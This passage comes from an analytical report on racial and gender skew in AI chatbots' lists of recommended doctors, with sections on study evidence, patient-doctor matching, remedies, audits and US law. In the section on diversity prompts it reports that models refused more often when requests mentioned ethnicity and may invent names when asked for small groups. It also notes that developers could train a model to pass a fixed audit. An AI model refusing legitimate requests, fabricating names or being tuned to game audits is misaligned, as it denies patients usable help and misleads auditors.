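| **ChatGPT's list, 2024** | As expected | None named | Too few | Too many | Too few |

No single cause explains the whole skew. Overcorrection is the only one that directly predicts a shortage of White doctors, but it also predicts a surplus of Hispanic doctors, and ChatGPT named too few of them. The shortage of White doctors may just result from the surplus of Asian doctors.

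Several causes together could explain the skew. For example, a preference for easily recalled names could raise the share of Asian doctors and lower the share of Hispanic ones, while overcorrection restored the share of women. But with this many possible causes, some combination would fit almost any list, so a good fit is weak evidence that a particular combination is right.

### Is any effect large enough?

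The size of the Asian surplus rules out more than its direction does. A group's share of a list depends on its share of the pool, meaning the doctors whom the model remembers or finds, and on how strongly the model prefers the group when choosing from that pool. To double a group's share by preference alone, the model must favour its members by this factor:

preference needed = 2 × (1 − share of pool) ÷ (1 − 2 × share of pool)

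If a quarter of the pool is Asian, a model would have to be three times as likely to pick an Asian doctor as an equivalent doctor from another group. Among five otherwise identical doctors, one of whom was Asian, it would pick the Asian doctor 43% of the time instead of 20%.

The measured name effects, one to three percentage points on a base of 20%, are far too small to double a group's share by themselves. The largest ethnic effect in Gillani and Baig's main experiment, for South Asian names, is a factor of about 1.16.

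Small advantages matter more near the top of a ranking, and listing ten oncologists from a big city is much more selective than picking one doctor out of five, but this explains only a little more of the skew. If doctors' scores follow a bell curve, an advantage that produces a factor of 1.16 when the model picks the top fifth produces one of about 1.3 when it picks the top hundredth. That would raise a group from 25% of the pool to about 30% of the list.

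Differences in visibility can be far larger. Even when Pagan and colleagues' models were given only the text of posts, the authors they recommended had an average of 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they did not recommend, although a few very large accounts influence such averages. In Żatuchin's study, three of the 939 professionals on the LinkedIn list received 45% of that list's mentions. If visibility differed between racial groups by even a fraction of this, the pool could be heavily skewed before the model chose anyone.

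The national benchmark could also account for much of the doubling. Agrawal does not give the number of Asian doctors, but suppose it was 36 of the 80, or 45%, almost double the national share of 23.4% for radiation oncologists. If Asian doctors made up 30% of oncologists in the ten cities, the expected number would be 24, and the surplus of 12, about one per city, would still be statistically significant. If they made up 35%, the surplus would be 8 and the p-value about 0.06, even without allowing for clustering. A local share somewhat above the national one, plus some luck, could therefore produce the reported result even if the model did not favor Asian doctors.

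So a doubling like the one Agrawal reports would have to come mainly from which doctors enter the pool, from the benchmark, or from chance. How much each contributed is unknown. The studies also used different models and specialties, so an effect that is small among invented family doctors could be larger among real oncologists.

Gillani and Baig's pilot with four larger Claude models is the main reason for caution. In the pilot, the models appeared to prefer East Asian names. If that preference were real and applied to all Asian doctors, it would raise their share from 25% of the pool to roughly 40% of the list, most of the way to doubling it. The pilot was too small to establish whether the preference is real, but Gillani and Baig used it to predict the models' choices on all 3,024 sets of cards and archived the predictions. Running one of those models on the full experiment would test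 them.

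## What does a skewed list cost, and can it be corrected?

A skewed list can send fewer patients to some doctors and make it harder for some patients to find a doctor they trust. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for chatbots, so estimates depend on related evidence. The easiest correction, asking the chatbot for a more diverse list, can make the list less accurate.

### What doctors lose

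Suppose one in ten new patients picks an oncologist from a chatbot's list, and the rest choose as they do now. A group of doctors with a representation ratio of 0.5 would get 5% fewer new patients. The effect of names alone would be much smaller. In Gillani and Baig's experiment, models chose male doctors about 6.5% less often than average, so under the same assumption male doctors would lose less than 1% of their new patients.

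People may follow such lists closely. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite research in which people making hiring decisions followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time. Patients probably follow AI recommendations less often, since they also have to consider insurance and distance, and many find an oncologist through another doctor's referral.

A small disadvantage could also grow. A doctor whom chatbots recommend gets more patients and therefore more reviews, and the models in the experiment preferred doctors with more reviews. But an oncologist whose schedule is already full would lose few patients by being left off a list.

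Doctors can offset some of the name effects, but only if the chatbot finds them. Gillani and Baig estimate that a recent review was worth as much as a $19 cut in the fee, and video or phone visits as much as a $14 cut, compared with $12.50 for a female name.

### What patients lose

A skewed list gives patients less choice, especially those looking for a doctor from a group with few oncologists. But a list that matched the demographics of the profession would not help those patients much. If 3% of oncologists are Black and a chatbot names ten oncologists at random, only about 26% of its lists will include a Black oncologist.

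The racial mix of a list is also a poor guide to whether a patient can manage without an interpreter, since a Hispanic oncologist may speak no Spanish and a White one may speak it fluently. *Navigating the cancer care continuum*, a comparison of Black and White breast cancer patients, cites studies of patient navigators, who guide people through treatment. In those studies, navigators who shared a patient's race and language helped minority patients get care sooner.

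### Does a matching doctor improve care?

The best-known evidence that matching patients with doctors of their own race saves lives has not held up well. *Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (2020) covered 1.8 million births in Florida from 1992 to 2015. It reported that Black newborns died more often than White newborns, but that the gap was half as large for Black newborns with a Black doctor. It found no such effect for mothers.

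A 2024 reanalysis in the same journal added an important variable, very low birth weight. Among Black newborns, 3.4% of those with White doctors had very low birth weights, compared with 1.4% of those with Black doctors. White doctors were therefore treating more of the babies most likely to die. According to the website Black Health, the effect of matching was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for the hospital and the doctor. The reanalysis removes most of the reason to believe that matching has a large effect on newborns, though it doesn't prove that there is no effect.

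The best evidence in favour of matching is a randomised trial in Oakland, California, published in 2019. The economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues assigned Black men to either a Black or a non-Black doctor. Before meeting the doctor, the two groups chose similar numbers of preventive services, such as blood tests and flu shots. Afterwards, the men with Black doctors chose more. Because assignment was random, this difference can't be explained by men who were keener on preventive care seeking out Black doctors. However, the trial did not measure whether the men lived longer.

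National survey data do not show the same benefit. *Patient-Clinician Sex and Race and/or Ethnicity Concordance and Adherence to Preventive Services* used a US survey from 2018 to 2020 and found no significant overall link between racial matching and getting recommended preventive care. Black women with a Black clinician were as likely to be up to date on breast cancer screening as those without one (ratio 1.00, margin of error 0.92 to 1.10). Both the trial and the survey could be right, because the trial tested first meetings, while people in a survey usually describe a clinician they already see and may have left an earlier one they distrusted.

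Matching has more support as a way to improve communication. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health* (Washington, Maitre and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 publications about Black patients, 22 of which contained original data. Evidence was strongest for communication, trust and satisfaction, and mixed for clinical outcomes. Most studies were observational. Most also reported "at least one favorable association", but this is a weak standard because a study with one positive result and four null ones would meet it.

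Other reviews disagree even about communication. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?* describes a 2018 review of 40 studies in which communication was almost always worse when a Black patient's doctor was of another race. *Navigating the cancer care continuum* cites a more recent review that found little or no difference. In the paper's own data, Black patients in particular valued having a doctor of their own race. That preference can be a good reason to help a patient find such a doctor, even if seeing one doesn't change the outcome of treatment.

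### Matching in cancer care

The most direct study of oncologists followed 443 people with chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer that patients control by taking pills for years. Montano-Campos, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used pharmacy records from Kaiser Permanente Southern California to measure how consistently the patients had their medicine available over five years (*Oncologist-Patient Concordance and Treatment Adherence in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*).

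| Patient and oncologist shared | Difference in adherence (percentage points) | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | +5.0 | −0.4 to 10.4 | 0.07 |
| Gender | +4.7 | 0.4 to 9.0 | 0.03 |
| Both | +6.7 | 0.2 to 13.1 | 0.047 |

Differences of this size would matter to patients, but the evidence for them is weak. The two significant results only just pass the threshold, and the three tests overlap. The study also excluded people whose cancer did not respond within six months, and it did not measure survival.

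The study provides almost no evidence about Black patients with Black oncologists. Only 17.2% of patients, or about 76 people, had an oncologist of their own race or ethnicity. The next table gives estimates of how many of these patients belonged to each group, assuming that all 117 oncologists saw equal numbers of patients and that the health system assigned patients without regard to race. Under these assumptions, 77 patients would be matched, which is very close to the actual number. The last column shows how many patients could be matched if they were sorted perfectly.

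| Group | Share of patients | Share of oncologists | Expected matched patients | Most patients who could have a matching oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9.3% | 68.4% | 28 | 100% |
| Black | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1 | 25% |
| Hispanic | 36.6% | 3.4% | 6 | 9% |
| White | 42.4% | 22.2% | 42 | 52% |

Even a perfect recommendation system could therefore have found a Hispanic oncologist for only about one in eleven of these Hispanic patients. A chatbot can direct patients to different doctors, but it can't create more doctors. (The Asian share of these oncologists, 68.4%, also shows how far a local benchmark can be from the national figure.)

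*A Review of Research on Disparities* describes studies in Detroit that video-recorded Black patients discussing treatment with oncologists who were not Black. Such recordings can show poor communication, but they can't show whether a Black oncologist would have communicated better.

### How people choose without a chatbot

A skewed list does less harm if it replaces a more skewed system, and doctors' referrals also show gender bias. *New Patient Referral Patterns May Reflect Gender Biases in Orthopedics* (Bertha, Visser and Haines, 2023) describes earlier research in which referrals to female surgeons fell more than referrals to male surgeons after a patient died, and rose less after a good outcome. After a bad experience with one woman, doctors also referred fewer patients to other women in her specialty, but a bad experience with one man did not have this effect on referrals to other men.

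Bertha and colleagues studied 2,642 new patients of seven orthopaedic surgeons, two of them women, at one US academic centre in 2019. Male doctors outside the department referred 376 patients to the two female surgeons, about 7% fewer than the 405 expected. Referrals from female doctors showed no such difference. But the published percentages imply that the female surgeons saw more new patients on average than the male surgeons, about 415 each compared with about 363.

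The paper concludes that patients also favour male surgeons, but its figures conflict. Of the 143 male patients who requested a specific surgeon, 42.0% asked for a man according to the text, but 58% did according to a table. The text is probably right, because the table's expected counts fit only if 83 of these patients asked for a woman. In that case, 121 of all 306 requests, or 40%, were for the two women, who made up 29% of the surgeons. Among female patients, 76.7% asked for a man, close to the 71% of surgeons who were men. With only two female surgeons in the study, one popular surgeon could account for much of this.

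The 7% shortfall is much smaller than the gap in Bing's 2023 list of eye doctors, which had about a sixteenth of the expected share of women. But ChatGPT's list that year had slightly more women than expected. A chatbot could therefore be better or worse than a referring doctor, depending on the product and the specialty.

The comparison is weaker for race. Gillani and Baig contrast their models' slight preference for minority doctors with human discrimination, but the studies they cite tested how employers treat job applicants and how people perceive names. Those studies don't show how patients or referring doctors treat minority oncologists. Bertha and colleagues cite a survey in which patients with a preference about their surgeon often mentioned age, race or religion, without saying which races they preferred.

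### Three views of a fair list

People who want lists to match the workforce can argue that a chatbot should not change who gets patients just because it is easier to use than a directory. Their standard treats every group alike, outsiders can check it, and it keeps technology companies from deciding which doctors deserve more attention. But a list could meet this standard and still preserve past unfairness in training and hiring.

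Others want chatbots to make underrepresented doctors easier to find. Their best argument is that a patient who wants a Black oncologist can easily search for years without meeting one by chance, so information about less common doctors is more useful. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* goes further, arguing that minority patients generally have better outcomes with doctors of their own background, and that a diverse workforce also reduces bias among other doctors. The newborn reanalysis and the null results for screening make the claim about outcomes less certain than the article suggests. The claim about bias supports training more minority doctors, which a chatbot's list does not do.

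A third group wants only expertise and availability to count. Someone with a rare sarcoma needs a doctor who has treated many sarcomas and can see them soon, and a worse choice could be fatal. This is a strong reason not to trade skill for demographic balance. But chatbots mostly have information about substitutes for expertise, such as fame, star ratings and university jobs. Choosing by those can disadvantage a group without improving care. Human referrals have the same problem. Bertha and colleagues cite research suggesting that these referrals do not reflect measures of clinical quality.

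The three views conflict less than they seem to. When a patient expresses no preference, the case for ranking oncologists by specialty, experience and availability is strongest. If the list's racial or gender makeup then differs from that of local oncologists, the chatbot may be measuring those criteria badly. When a patient asks for a woman or a Spanish speaker, the chatbot can meet that request without rebalancing other patients' lists.

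### Asking for diversity in the prompt

To measure the effect of asking for a particular mix of people, Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked 22 models for 100 leading physicists, then added requests for a generally diverse list, an equal balance of genders or ethnic groups, or members of one group only.

Asking for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity made the lists more diverse in that respect but had little effect on other kinds of diversity. Asking only for a "diverse" list increased only gender diversity. Both kinds of request tended to reduce the share of names that matched a real physicist in the researchers' database. Models also refused more often when requests mentioned ethnicity, which could prevent a patient with a legitimate preference from getting a list.

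Accuracy was lowest when users asked only for women, only for Black physicists or only for people with few citations. It stayed high when they asked only for men. Some of the people missing from the database may have been real, since it covered only authors in one society's journals. But a model asked for 100 members of a small group may also run out of real names it can produce and generate fake ones. A patient who asks for ten Black oncologists in a city that has six could get fake names for the same reason.

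Adding web search did not solve the problem when two Gemini models were asked to list famous physicists. Asking for diversity with search turned on improved the lists' diversity and their match with the profession less than asking without search, and it produced fewer usable answers. When the request was for Black physicists only, search also lowered accuracy. Searching local hospital directories for oncologists could work better than searching for famous physicists did.

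Agrawal's test with invented patients shows that asking a model to include a group can make it include too many people from that group. Agrawal added "Please include Native American in demographics" to a prompt that asked for one cancer case at a time, and collected 100 new cases each from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. ChatGPT produced too many Native American patients even by the paper's benchmark, which was mistakenly set at about 35 times their true share.

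The wording partly explains this. Each case has one patient, so a model can include a Native American only by making that patient Native American, and following the instruction every time would give 100%. The problem is milder for lists of doctors. If a patient asks for ten oncologists including a Black one, at least 10% of the list will be Black, more than three times the profession's 3%. That is fine if the patient wants to meet a Black oncologist, but adding the same request to every query as a hidden instruction would produce a new skew.

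### Changing the system

Starting from a complete directory is a better remedy for missing and fabricated names. Software could first select every nearby oncologist who treats the patient's cancer and accepts new patients, and the model could then explain the options. Espín-Noboa and Méndez similarly recommend separate steps for finding candidates, matching them to real people and recording where the information came from. An auditor could then see at which step a group dropped out.

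No published test seems to have compared the race and gender of the doctors a model recommends with and without a complete directory. Giving the model a complete directory should help most with differences in visibility, which probably matter more than names do. But if 200 oncologists qualify and the screen shows only ten, the method for choosing those ten can bring the skew back.

Shuffling the order prevents the same doctors from always being last. In Gillani and Baig's experiment, being listed first, compared with the average of the other places, was worth about as much as an $11 fee discount. Shuffling doesn't remove that advantage, but spreads it fairly among the listed doctors over many requests. It can also hide useful information, because a patient with sarcoma should see the sarcoma specialist at the top of the list. It therefore makes most sense to shuffle only doctors who suit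 the patient equally well. Shuffling doesn't help doctors who are left off the list.

Filters let patients state what they want. A gender filter is easy because the federal registry records sex, and a language filter only requires asking each clinic. A race filter is harder because the registry doesn't record race, and guessing it from names would mislead patients. Some patients could also use a race filter to avoid minority doctors. As a reasonable compromise, doctors could describe their own background if they wish, and the chatbot could use that description only when a patient asks. None of these options would change the list for patients who don't use them.

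Outside audits can show whether a correction to a list worked, though they do not correct the list. In Gillani and Baig's experiment, the preference for female names ranged from near zero in one model to clearly positive in others, so a result for one model cannot be assumed to hold for another. Gillani and Baig propose repeating the same test for every model release and checking for bias in both directions. Testing matters because models hardly ever mention names in their stated reasons, so a rule that only required explanations would miss the effect.

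An audit can also mislead if all its requests come from one place. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that requests from users in South Africa produced less accurate lists of scholars, while those from Japan produced accurate but unusually uniform ones. For oncologists, auditors should vary the city and the description of the patient. They should test real lists as well as invented profiles, because invented profiles cannot show which doctors the chatbot fails to find. Developers could train a model to pass a fixed test, so some questions should be new each time.

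### What US rules cover

Federal health law may protect doctors from discrimination in these lists, but its reach is uncertain. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It protects any "individual", not just patients, so its wording does not clearly exclude doctors. It could apply to a hospital that takes federal funds and uses a chatbot to recommend its staff. It is much less likely to cover a company that offers a general chatbot to the public, unless the company receives federal money for a health programme.

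The regulations under Section 1557 also fit these lists poorly. The 2024 version bars discrimination through tools that support clinical decisions about patients, and it excludes employers' employment practices. It is unclear whether recommending an oncologist counts as supporting a clinical decision or as an employment practice. The details also change often, since the federal health department issued different versions in 2016 and 2020.

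The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", but it does not set a benchmark for lists of people or mention recommended doctors.

The order, as signed, bars developers from deliberately building ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. A chatbot could probably still find a female oncologist for a patient who asked for one, but secretly adjusting every list to include more women might not be allowed, at least if the developer wanted to sell the model to the government. The order does not directly restrict chatbots that companies offer to the public, though a company may prefer to build one model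 for both markets.
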